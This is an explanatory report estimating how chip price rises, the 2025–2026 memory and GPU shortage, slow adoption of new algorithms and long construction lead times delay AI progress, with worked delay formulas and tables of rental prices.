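# Hardware Cost, Chip Supply and the Spread of New Algorithms in AI Progress

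## How chips, spending and algorithms combine in AI progress

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks: large collections of numbers, or parameters, that a computer adjusts repeatedly until the network predicts its training data well. This takes enormous amounts of arithmetic, which developers do on specialised chips. The systems have improved because developers have put more arithmetic into them and found methods that get more out of each calculation. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field written with guidance from over 100 experts, finds that more computing power in initial training still improves models, while a growing share of the gains comes from techniques applied afterwards.

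Chips are expensive and can run short. Methods are cheaper to copy once published, but developers do not all adopt them at once. We need a few definitions and some arithmetic to estimate whether a sharp rise in chip prices would delay AI progress by months or years, and how long a good method takes to become standard practice.

### The quantities and how they multiply

Compute is the number of calculations that go into training, testing or running a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases on the inputs to AI development, estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

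Price-performance is the amount of compute that a dollar buys. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the economy that Epoch AI built, the worked example is Nvidia's H100 chip. At a price of roughly $30,000 it performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3 × 10²² a year if it never rests, so each dollar buys around 10¹⁸ FLOP a year. Real chips do rest. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, allow for this when they turn FLOP into dollars: they divide the size of a run by what one chip achieves in an hour, then multiply by the hourly rent. They assume that ordinary training gets 15 to 35% of a chip's peak speed. Take a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, running at a quarter of that, for $2 an hour. A dollar then buys about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs some $22 million. In general:

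compute = spending × price-performance

For a single small buyer, the two terms on the right are independent, since the tenth chip costs about as much as the first. But they are linked for the industry as a whole, because chip factories and their suppliers cannot expand at will. *GATE* therefore assumes that the cost of each unit rises as total purchases grow.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a method gets from a given amount of compute. Anson Ho explains it with a curve in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Capability rises as training compute increases, and a better method moves the whole curve to the left, so that a developer reaches the old level with less. Suppose a new method needs only a third of the compute. Efficiency has tripled, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP is now worth what 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have been worth before. Researchers call this second figure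 effective compute, and it only has meaning relative to the methods of some fixed year:

effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

Ho counts better training data as algorithmic progress, and suspects that data accounts for much of the gain. The single multiplier is a simplification, because a new method can make the curve steeper as well as shift it sideways, and its benefit then depends on how much compute it gets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues studied small models and could explain less than 100-fold of an estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Much of the remainder seems to come from methods that help more at larger scale. The two factors in the equation are therefore not fully separate, which matters for the delay calculation.

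### Experiments, final training and serving

An AI developer uses its chips to run experiments that test ideas at various scales, to do the final training run of each model it releases, and to run the finished models for customers. Experiments and final training together make up R&D compute.

Final training runs, which are what people usually mean by the cost of a model, take a small share of a developer's R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu estimate that they took 9.6% of the about $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed the totals, they estimate 22.6% and 12.3% respectively. These estimates have wide error bars. They also measure spending rather than operations, and since experiments leave chips idle more often, final runs probably take a somewhat larger share of operations.

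Anthropic, the developer of Claude, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went to serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic says in the filing that its compute is "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and that demand has consistently exceeded supply, so the company has to keep choosing which workloads get less compute than they need.

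A developer can also substitute running compute for training compute. A model that works longer on each question gives better answers, and in *GATE*, using 10 to 100 times as much compute per question can replace a tenfold increase in training compute. This works only up to a few factors of ten, and the developer has to pay for the extra running compute with every question but pays for training only once. FLOP is also a less precise measure for running models than for training them. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

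### How fast each factor grows

Training compute grows by the growth in spending multiplied by the growth in chip performance per dollar. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the cost of training frontier models (those among the most capable of their time) rises 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold growth a year. Epoch AI's direct measurement of training compute for frontier language models gives fivefold growth a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. The periods differ, so the close match is partly luck. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth.

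Other estimates are a little lower. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010 across all kinds of AI models, again mostly because of spending. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI recommended four- to fivefold annual growth as the baseline for expectations. Companies' total compute spending is growing at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. The compute used in a final training run need not follow the company's total from year to year. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI points out, while OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

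The world's supply of chips grows more slowly than this. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter increases 2.5-fold a year, so a leading developer can keep growing faster only by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A leading developer's share can therefore still rise, but not indefinitely. A company that held an eighth of the world's compute and quadrupled its holdings every year, while the total grew 2.5-fold, would own all of it in about four and a half years.

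The usual estimate is that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year. It comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of models up to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) argues for 16- to 60-fold a year on more recent models. The calculations below use threefold as the low end of a very uncertain range.

### What a one-off price rise costs in time

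Suppose that compute grows by a factor g every year. After t years a developer has gᵗ times what it has today. Now let the price of chips jump once, by a factor p, and let everything else go on as before: spending follows the path it would have followed anyway, and price-performance improves at its old rate from the new, worse level. Each dollar buys 1/p as much, so after t years the developer has gᵗ/p. How much later does it reach a level that it would otherwise have reached at time T? Call the delay d. Then

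gᵀ⁺ᵈ / p = gᵀ, so gᵈ = p, and d = ln(p) / ln(g).

T has dropped out. A one-off price rise costs the same number of months whether the goal is one year away or ten.

If training compute grows by a factor of g = 4 per year, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, doubling chip prices causes a delay of ln(2)/ln(4) = 0.5 years, or six months. Epoch AI's central estimate would give a shorter delay. A three-year delay would require prices to rise by a factor of 4³ = 64, which would bring the $30,000 chip to about $1.9 million.

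The calculation above includes only growth in compute. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, and higher chip prices don't slow that improvement, effective compute grows twelvefold a year rather than fourfold. A doubling of chip prices then delays progress by ln(2)/ln(12) = 0.28 years, or about 3.3 months, and a three-year delay would require prices to rise 1,728-fold.

| Price rise | Growth 2.5× a year (world chip sales) | Growth 4× a year | Growth 5× a year (frontier training) | Growth 12× a year (4× compute, 3× methods) |
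|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.3 months | 3.5 months | 3.0 months | 2.0 months |
| 2-fold | 9.1 months | 6.0 months | 5.2 months | 3.3 months |
| 4-fold | 18 months | 12 months | 10 months | 6.7 months |
| 10-fold | 30 months | 20 months | 17 months | 11 months |
| 64-fold | 54 months | 36 months | 31 months | 20 months |

In the first year or two, the delay would be shorter than the formula gives, because a price rise affects only new chips. Suppose a developer owns one unit of compute and would have owned four a year from now. If prices double, it buys one and a half new units instead of three and ends the year with two and a half. That puts it four months behind its old schedule, instead of the six the formula gives. After two years the gap is five and a half months, and it approaches six as the old chips become a small share of the fleet. Long contracts soften the effect further.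 Anthropic, for example, links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead.

The assumption that spending stays unchanged is less certain. Developers might pay the higher price in full and lose no time, or they might cut their budgets. Their response depends on the price elasticity of demand, e. If the price rises by a factor of p, the quantity they buy falls by a factor of pᵉ, and the delay is e × ln(p)/ln(g). Spending is unchanged when e = 1. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes an industry in which compute keeps getting cheaper but total spending rises because usage grows even faster. Taken at face value, this implies an elasticity above 1, in which case more expensive chips would shrink budgets and the six-month estimate would be too low. But demand for AI was also growing for other reasons over the same period, so this pattern doesn't establish the elasticity.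 A company that turns customers away for lack of chips seems more likely to pay the higher price than to cut back.

### What slower growth costs

A lasting fall in the growth rate of compute delays progress far more than a one-off rise in prices. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, multiplying it by K takes ln(K)/ln(g) years, so halving ln(g) doubles every remaining wait. For example, if growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year, a thousandfold increase in compute takes ten years instead of five. A one-off doubling of prices would have delayed the same increase by only six months. The delay from slower growth also increases with the distance to the goal, from one extra year for a level that was one year away to ten extra years for a level that was ten years away.

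Better methods also reduce the delay caused by slower growth in compute. If compute growth slows from fourfold to twofold a year while methods keep improving threefold a year, growth in effective compute falls from twelvefold to sixfold a year. The wait for a given increase in effective compute then lengthens by 39%, whereas it would double if methods did not improve.

Compute growth could slow that far if spending stopped growing. Compute would then grow only as fast as chips improve, at 1.49-fold a year, and the thousandfold increase would take 17 years instead of the roughly four it takes on present trends. Stagnant chip technology would have a smaller effect. If price-performance froze while spending kept rising 3.5-fold a year, waits for a given amount of compute would lengthen by about a third. A limit on the length of training runs would also slow growth less. Runs have become 1.4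 times longer each year since 2020, and Epoch AI argues that they stop making economic sense beyond about nine months, a limit the trend reaches around 2027. If developers did not compensate with more chips, compute growth would fall from fivefold to 3.6-fold a year, and waits would lengthen by a quarter. Expensive hardware would therefore probably delay AI by many years only if it stopped budgets from growing.

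### When a method counts as adopted

The answer to the second question, how long a method takes to become standard, depends on the start and end points chosen. The start could be the first appearance of the idea, which often comes years early in a small paper that few people read, sometimes for a different purpose. It could also be the first paper to show convincingly that the method works on the kind of model developers care about. The end could be when a frontier laboratory first uses the method in a leading model, when a widely used software library supports it so that an ordinary engineer can switch it on, or when most new leading models use it.

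In this invented example, a new training method takes almost five years to spread. Two students publish it in January 2018 and try it on a toy problem. In March 2020 a larger group shows that it saves a third of the compute on a big language model. A frontier laboratory uses it for a model in September 2020, a popular library adds it in June 2021, and by December 2022 more than half of new leading models rely on it.

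| | First frontier use | Library support | Majority use |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first idea | 32 months | 41 months | 59 months |
| From the first convincing paper | 6 months | 15 months | 33 months |

Six different lags can be measured from this one history, ranging from half a year to almost five years, and none of them is wrong. First frontier use matters for forecasting the most capable system in the world, while majority use matters for estimating how quickly the rest of the industry catches up. Strictly, the adoption lag is the time from a technique's first publication or release to its use in most new leading models. Measuring it still requires a judgement about which publication counts as the first. If the large group of 2020 only scaled up the students' method, the lag is 59 months. If it had to rework the method to make it useful, the 2020 paper is the first publication and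 the lag is 33 months.

Secrecy makes the dates even less certain, because a laboratory may have used a method long before anybody published it, and outsiders may never find out. Denain and Wu list several ways ideas still spread, including publications, rumours, training on the output of a rival's model, and working backwards from how that model behaves. Sometimes learning that something is possible is enough for another laboratory to work out how to do it.

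### Why the two questions belong together

The estimate that a doubling of chip prices delays effective compute by 3.3 months assumed that more expensive chips don't slow the search for better algorithms. They may slow it, because researchers test methods on the same chips. At the opposite extreme, if algorithmic efficiency depended only on how much compute developers have had to work with, a price doubling would put both compute and efficiency six months behind schedule, delaying effective compute by six months. On these growth rates, the delay is between 3.3 and 6 months, depending on how much chip time it takes to find a better algorithm. The finding of Gundlach and colleagues supports a longer delay within this range, since methods that pay off mainly at large scale lose some of their value when compute is smaller.

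Copying other developers' methods can save chips, but it is unclear how many. A developer some way behind the leaders should be able to skip many of their failed experiments and put more of its compute into final training. MiniMax's spending fits that prediction, but Z.ai's does not. Both companies still spend far more on experiments than on final runs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* takes this as a sign that developers who borrow ideas still need to experiment.

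A new method has no effect until someone trains or runs a model with it. A faster way to carry out the same calculation can help immediately on chips the developer already owns, but a new architecture has to wait for the next training run, which a company short of chips may postpone. Scarce hardware can therefore delay the adoption of new methods.

Slow adoption of new methods acts like a rise in chip prices. When methods improve threefold a year, a developer that adopts them a year late gets a third as much effective compute from each chip, as if it were paying triple. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, this developer is, by the delay formula, a little over five months behind a rival with the same chips. Likewise, a developer whose chip prices have doubled could make up for the increase by adopting new methods seven and a half months sooner, provided it was already at least that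 late.

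## The memory and GPU shortage of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, AI developers faced the kind of rise in chip prices that the delay formula describes, and many buyers had to wait months for chips. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia first built for video game graphics and which also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. The main component in short supply was memory.

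### From AI demand to dearer chips

An AI processor can calculate only as fast as data reaches it, so each one has stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) chips mounted right beside it. Manufacturers build HBM from dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the ordinary working memory of phones, laptops and cars, so every silicon wafer used for HBM is unavailable for those products. *Rampant AI Demand for Memory Is Fueling a Growing Chip Crisis* (Mochizuki, 2026) reports that one rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips uses enough memory for a thousand high-end smartphones.

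Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet raised their spending from $217 billion in 2024 to about $360 billion in 2025, mostly to build data centres, and were estimated to spend $650 billion in 2026. Memory makers responded by moving wafers to HBM. It took up 19% of DRAM wafers in 2025, and the consultancy TrendForce expected that share to reach 23% in 2026. Even a small shortage of DRAM raised prices sharply. One broker that Mochizuki cites put the shortfall at 4%, while the price of one type of DRAM rose 75% in a month.

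Supply could not catch up quickly. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90% of the world's DRAM, and a new plant costs $15–20 billion and takes several years to start working, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. In 2025, OpenAI reportedly secured agreements for up to 900,000 wafers a month, about 40% of world output. Agreements of that size give other buyers a reason to order early, even if OpenAI never takes the full amount.

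Logic dies, the parts of AI chips that do the arithmetic, were a smaller problem at first. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's HBM and over 90% of its capacity for advanced packaging, the process that joins memory to processor, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. They could therefore take more logic capacity from other products, but other buyers had almost no HBM or packaging capacity left to take.

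*The Great GPU Shortage*, by the industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, traces how the memory shortage went on to affect rented computing power. In early 2026, contract prices for ordinary server and mobile memory were heading for four to five times their level of a year before. Server makers raised their own prices by more than the extra memory cost them. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new GPU clusters because they no longer expected a good return. Those chips never reached the rental market, just as coding agents and image generators were pushing up demand. The account is plausible, but SemiAnalysis does not say how many clusters were abandoned, so it remains unclear how much of the shortage came from memory and how much from demand. The firm also helps AI laboratories find chips to rent, which gives it good information and some stake in the market.

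### Three kinds of price

Component, purchase and rental prices all rose in this shortage, but by very different amounts. Component prices are what a chip designer such as Nvidia pays for parts, purchase prices are what a cloud company pays for the finished chip or server, and rental prices are what a developer pays to use it for an hour.

Epoch AI estimates that HBM made up 52% of the component costs of AI chips in the first quarter of 2024 and 63% in the last quarter of 2025. The ranges are 48–56% and 60–67%, counting only uncertainty about memory prices. Total spending on components grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase. These figures do not separate the effect of higher memory prices from that of more memory per chip, and they end before the steepest price rises of 2026.

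When component prices jump, the cost of renting chips rises by a smaller percentage. Suppose components make up a quarter of a chip's selling price and the price of HBM doubles. The designer's component bill rises by 63%. If the designer passes on exactly that extra cost, the chip becomes about 16% more expensive. According to Epoch AI, servers account for 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre, so the cost of providing each rented hour rises by at most about 9%. Rents rose by far more. The rest of the increase presumably came from ordinary memory in the servers, the margins of server makers and cloud companies, and renters outbidding each other.

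Purchase prices also depend on where the chips are sold. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips costs about $600,000 internationally and a reported $2.8 million in China, where export controls bar them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

Rental prices also depend on the type of contract. Most of the market by value runs on privately negotiated contracts of at least six months. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers, sellers and cloud companies each month to estimate the going rate for a one-year contract on an H100, the usual benchmark. For on-demand rentals, a provider changes its posted price only when its chips sit idle or run out, so the price can stay flat for months while the market tightens.

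These measures can move in opposite directions. The one-year contract price rose through the first quarter of 2026, while hourly rates for the H100 on Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, fell to about 23% below their January level, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). The hourly rates rose sharply only in May. By early September, the Ornn rate had risen 22% in a month, according to 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a wide gap between an index of actual transactions and the median of 36 advertised rates.

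| Price of one H100 for an hour | Date | Price |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | October 2025 | $1.70 |
| One-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | March 2026 | $2.35 |
| Ornn hourly rate (정) | early August 2026 | $2.69 |
| Ornn hourly rate (정) | 7 September 2026 | $3.28 |
| Transaction index (EconoTimes) | mid-October 2026 | $2.74 |
| Median advertised rate (EconoTimes) | 12–18 October 2026 | $3.53 |

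Rents appear to double in a year between the first row and the last, but part of that gap is unrelated to the shortage, because one figure is a negotiated contract price and the other is an asking price.

Rents rose more for newer chips. Since January 2026 they had climbed 160% for Nvidia's H200 and 120% for its B200, but only 35% for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. It took the figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which used Ornn's data. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* cites the same firm and data but gives rises of 143%, 111% and 54%, respectively. Both articles report that the H200 rose most and that even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

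### What the rise costs in time

The one-year contract price rose from $1.70 to $2.35, a factor of 1.38. For a developer whose compute grows fourfold a year, the delay formula gives a delay of ln(1.38)/ln(4) = 0.23 years, or 2.8 months. If methods also improve threefold a year and the shortage doesn't slow them, the delay in effective compute is about 1.5 months.

This estimate may be too low, because it assumes that the price would have stayed at $1.70 without the shortage. Before late 2025, most people in the industry expected H100 rental prices to drop considerably as newer chips arrived. The 1.49-fold yearly gain in chip performance per dollar is a rough guide to the expected drop, and at that rate $1.70 would have fallen to about $1.44 after five months. The March price was 63% above that, which implies a delay of 4.2 months.

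The 160% rise in H200 rents would mean a delay of just over eight months for a developer that rents all its chips at short notice and at autumn 2026 prices. But frontier laboratories rent mainly on long contracts, at prices they fixed earlier.

The formula also fits a single buyer better than a whole industry. SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools earn their users five to ten times what they cost, so prices could rise a lot before demand fell. Such buyers pay the higher price and lose little time. But when the world's supply of chips is fixed for the year, a higher bid only moves chips from one buyer to another. The delay to the industry depends on how many chips the shortage kept out of service, which rental prices don't measure.

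### Who got the chips

Early in 2026 SemiAnalysis tried to rent 64 H100s or H200s, a tiny order for a frontier laboratory. Half of the providers it asked had none left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Cloud companies were also waiting for new Blackwell clusters, which were not due until June or July.

Buyers were still waiting for GPUs in autumn. *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (Kawale and Srivastav, 2026) found that start-ups there were waiting three to four months. Suppliers promised delivery in three to six months to Juspay, a payments company that buys chips from its own cash flow. Young companies often receive free cloud credits, so price was not their main difficulty. The delay formula leaves out most of the damage here, because a start-up whose engineers sit idle for a quarter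 loses three months even if the price of the chip has not changed.

Contract lengths help explain which customers have to wait for chips. AI laboratories sign contracts for four or five years and take 50 or 100 megawatts at a time, enough for tens of thousands of chips. Cloud companies like these deals because they can borrow against them. The laboratories renewed their older H100 contracts when these ran out in 2026, so those chips did not return to the market. Smaller customers, who rarely know their needs three years ahead, competed for what was left.

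The large laboratories were short of compute too, but they could pass some of the shortage on to their users. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) reports that OpenAI scaled back its video generator Sora to free compute for its core services, and that users of Anthropic's Claude Code hit their usage limits sooner than expected. These examples concern products and don't show whether the companies also cut research, which would matter more for the speed of progress.

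### Spending and compute

The leading laboratories' compute budgets kept growing through the shortage, about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI reported in November that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's president said in testimony that its compute bill for 2026 would be $50 billion, three times the 2025 figure.

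But spending and compute grow at different rates when the price of compute changes. OpenAI's data centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, roughly tripling each year. Because newer chips do more with each watt, its computing power grew about fourfold a year. If a company triples its spending while the price of a unit of compute falls by a quarter, its compute quadruples. If the price stays constant, its compute triples, and if the price rises by 38%, it gets only 2.2 times as much. So a developer could keep tripling its spending each year while its annual compute growth fell by almost half, from 4 times to 2.2 times.

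In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for part of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre and all of Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. If the payment covered only Colossus 1, it would come to $5.70 per hour for each H100's worth of compute, more than double the contract price in March. The true figure is lower because the payment also covers an unknown part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI still suspects that it includes a large premium.

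Physical measures suggest that compute kept growing. In May 2026 some forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of the year, which Epoch AI translates into another fourfold rise in computing power. Shipments are firmer evidence than forecasts, and Epoch AI estimates that shipments of the AI chips Broadcom makes for Google, measured in computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Worldwide, the compute of newly sold chips is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant, and buyers may have been between chip generations. The shortage persisted because demand grew even faster than supply. Axios reported in April that even capital spending of nearly $700 billion in 2026 was not buying enough compute to meet demand.

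Money does not seem to have held the leaders back. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's building plans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That matters because the longest delays in the earlier calculations arose when budgets stopped growing.

### Did progress slow in 2026?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen almost linearly since September 2024, at 14 points a year. If the shortage had slowed progress sharply, the best score should have risen more slowly in 2026.

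Growth in the record score on Epoch AI's index did not slow. The record rose 12.4 points between December 2024 and December 2025, from OpenAI's o1 to GPT-5.2 Pro. Over the next six months it rose another 7.4 points, to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5, a pace of about 15 points a year. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which came out in July, scored slightly lower, but Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September, which is still about 15 points a year since December 2025. Later scores are harder to compare. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 led the index in November, but by then Epoch AI had changed the statistical model behind it.

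The index is too coarse to rule out a short delay. At 14 points a year, a delay of 2.8 months would lower scores by 3.3 points, and the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, about three points either side of its score. A one-off price rise would also shift the trend line slightly to the right without changing its slope. The data therefore count against a delay of a year but provide very little evidence about a delay of three months.

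Better methods could also have hidden the effect of a loss of compute. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), progress sped up on three of four measures of capability once reasoning models arrived in 2024. These models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, improved two to three times as fast as other models. The three measures favour programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers can train on the result. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts at a task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. If reasoning methods were still improving models in 2026, the index could have kept rising at its usual rate with less compute than developers had planned.

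Laboratories trained the models of early 2026 largely on chips that they or their cloud providers had ordered before rents rose. If a cloud company abandoned a cluster in January 2026, a developer that buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, as Anthropic does, would lack that cluster for training runs in 2027. A flat year for the index in 2027 would therefore be better evidence about the shortage's effect than a good year in 2026 is.

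Developers also paused some training in 2026 for safety reasons. Both pauses and chip shortages delay models, so any slowdown in late 2026 or 2027 could have either cause. Pauses also free chips for other work.

Even perfect measurements would not settle whether the shortage slowed progress, because nobody can observe 2026 with plentiful memory. With more chips, laboratories might have done bigger training runs and pushed the index above its old trend, or they might equally have served more customers, with no effect on the index. The shortage was also partly a result of progress, since better coding agents brought in the customers and revenue that paid for more chips. Fast progress would therefore tend to coincide with scarce chips, whether or not the scarcity then slowed progress. Laboratories' records of the experiments they postponed would be better evidence than any index.

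### The shortage of 2020 to 2022

The previous chip shortage began during the Covid pandemic, when people working from home bought more electronics and the cheap, basic chips that control cars and power supplies ran out. Carmakers such as Ford and Volkswagen had to stop production. AI companies had no real part in that shortage but caused the one in 2026, which again hurt carmakers and phone makers, this time by raising the price of memory.

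*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) lists the earlier chip shortage as one possible cause of slower growth in the training compute of the largest AI systems. In its dataset of 123 notable systems, the compute of ordinary systems doubled every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022, or grew about 4.3-fold a year. The compute of the largest systems doubled every 9.9 months from late 2015 onwards, or grew about 2.3-fold a year.

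The dates don't fit well, because the slower trend starts in 2015, five years before the shortage. Sevilla and colleagues review an earlier analysis which found that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero from 2017. Most of that flat period came before chips ran short. The slower trend also rests on just 16 systems, and Sevilla and colleagues warn that it may be noise. Later data also show no sign of a stall. Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, including during the shortage, though it might have grown faster with more chips.

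### What suppliers expect from 2027 to 2030

Memory makers expect the shortage to get worse before it eases. SK Hynix's chief executive said in July 2026 that 2027 would be the industry's worst year ever for supply, and Micron's chief executive expects 2027 and 2028 to be "much tighter" than 2026, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. Micron has reportedly already sold three quarters of its 2027 HBM, at prices well above those of 2026. Samsung has sold almost 80% of its 2027 memory. SK Hynix's chairman thinks production will fall about 20% short of demand until at least 2030.

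These companies profit when customers believe memory will stay scarce. The sceptics have interests too. The head of Acer, a computer maker that has to buy memory, thinks prices could level off in 2027 as cheap Chinese chips arrive. Experts quoted by a South Korean publication in October expect a flood of new supply in 2029, and the industry's history of boom and bust lends some support to that warning.

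Even if SK Hynix's chairman is right, a constant 20% gap would delay AI by only about two months. If AI developers got a fifth fewer chips than they wanted every year, the effect would be the same as a 25% price rise, which fourfold annual growth would make up for in that time. Only a gap that widened every year would cause a long delay.

HBM could produce such a gap. Until now its makers have expanded output partly by taking wafers from ordinary memory, which is quicker than building plants. A Samsung executive expects HBM to rise from 20% of DRAM production in 2026 to nearly 30% in 2027, and some forecasts put it near 40% by 2029. That doubling in three years would add about 26% a year, while the computing power of new AI chips has been growing 2.5-fold a year. Memory that stores more per wafer and chips that need less memory for each calculation will make up part of the difference. The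 rest has to come from new plants, most of which will not produce anything before the end of the decade if SK Hynix's chairman is right that adequate wafer capacity is four to five years away.

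## Why larger computing projects take longer to build

Besides memory plants, a growing AI developer depends on data centres, power stations and eventually new processor factories, which are also slow to build. In a 2025 essay, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that compute growth will slow because of lead times, meaning the time from the decision to build computing capacity to its use. Investors don't know what AI will earn, so they raise spending in steps and check the results of each step before paying for the next. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait for those results.

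### Why investors go step by step

The hardware for the second phase of Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, cost nearly $10 billion. A project a thousand times larger would cost at least $10 trillion, and an investor who overestimated the returns would lose an enormous amount. An investor who tried a tenfold increase first could stop there if the results were poor.

Economic models can leave out this caution. In the basic version of *GATE*, a planner who knows in advance what AI will be worth finds it best to invest $25 trillion today, a result that Edelman and Ho call dubious. An optional setting makes the planner uncertain, which lowers investment over time. Real investors have behaved more like the uncertain planner. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

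AI developers face the same problem when they buy compute. Small changes in monthly growth compound so quickly that Anthropic's finance chief calls the range of outcomes one to two years ahead "really, really wide", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has accused some rivals of "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks. But caution has risks too, and Kim argues in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic underestimated demand and is likely to suffer for it.

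### From renting chips to building a factory

Edelman and Ho estimate the lead time for each type of project, along with the investment at which a developer starts to need it.

| Project | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
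| Upgrading a chip plant | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip plant | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

When the source was written, a customer could reserve hundreds of GPUs from a cloud company within days. Buying tens of thousands took longer because the buyer had to negotiate and wait for delivery. Meta, for example, needed six months to add 10,000 A100 chips to a research cluster. A project with hundreds of thousands of chips usually also needs a new building, and one that draws more than a gigawatt may need a new power plant. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build.

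The largest projects in the table need more chips than the world's existing plants can produce. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI processors, produced one to two million H100s in 2024, while a $300 billion investment might require tens or hundreds of millions of GPUs. A manufacturer can expand an existing plant with new machines, which take 12 to 18 months to arrive and more time to install and tune. A new plant takes around three years to build, and permits and preparation can add years.

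The rule of one extra year per tenfold increase summarises this table, and it depends heavily on the last row, the new chip plant. A straight line fitted to the middle of each row, with renting placed at $30 million, rises by about a year for each tenfold increase, or about nine months if the chip plant is left out. Several of the estimates are also judgement calls. For example, Edelman and Ho put power plants near the low end of the historical range because they expect strong demand to remove some obstacles.

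### How an extra year becomes a five-year delay

Their main example is OpenAI, which they credit with over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. They took the growth rate from its spending, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion a year later. At that pace, a trillion-dollar stock of compute takes

ln(1,000/15) / ln(2.2) = 5.3 years,

which means late 2030. With longer lead times, Edelman and Ho expect it around 2035.

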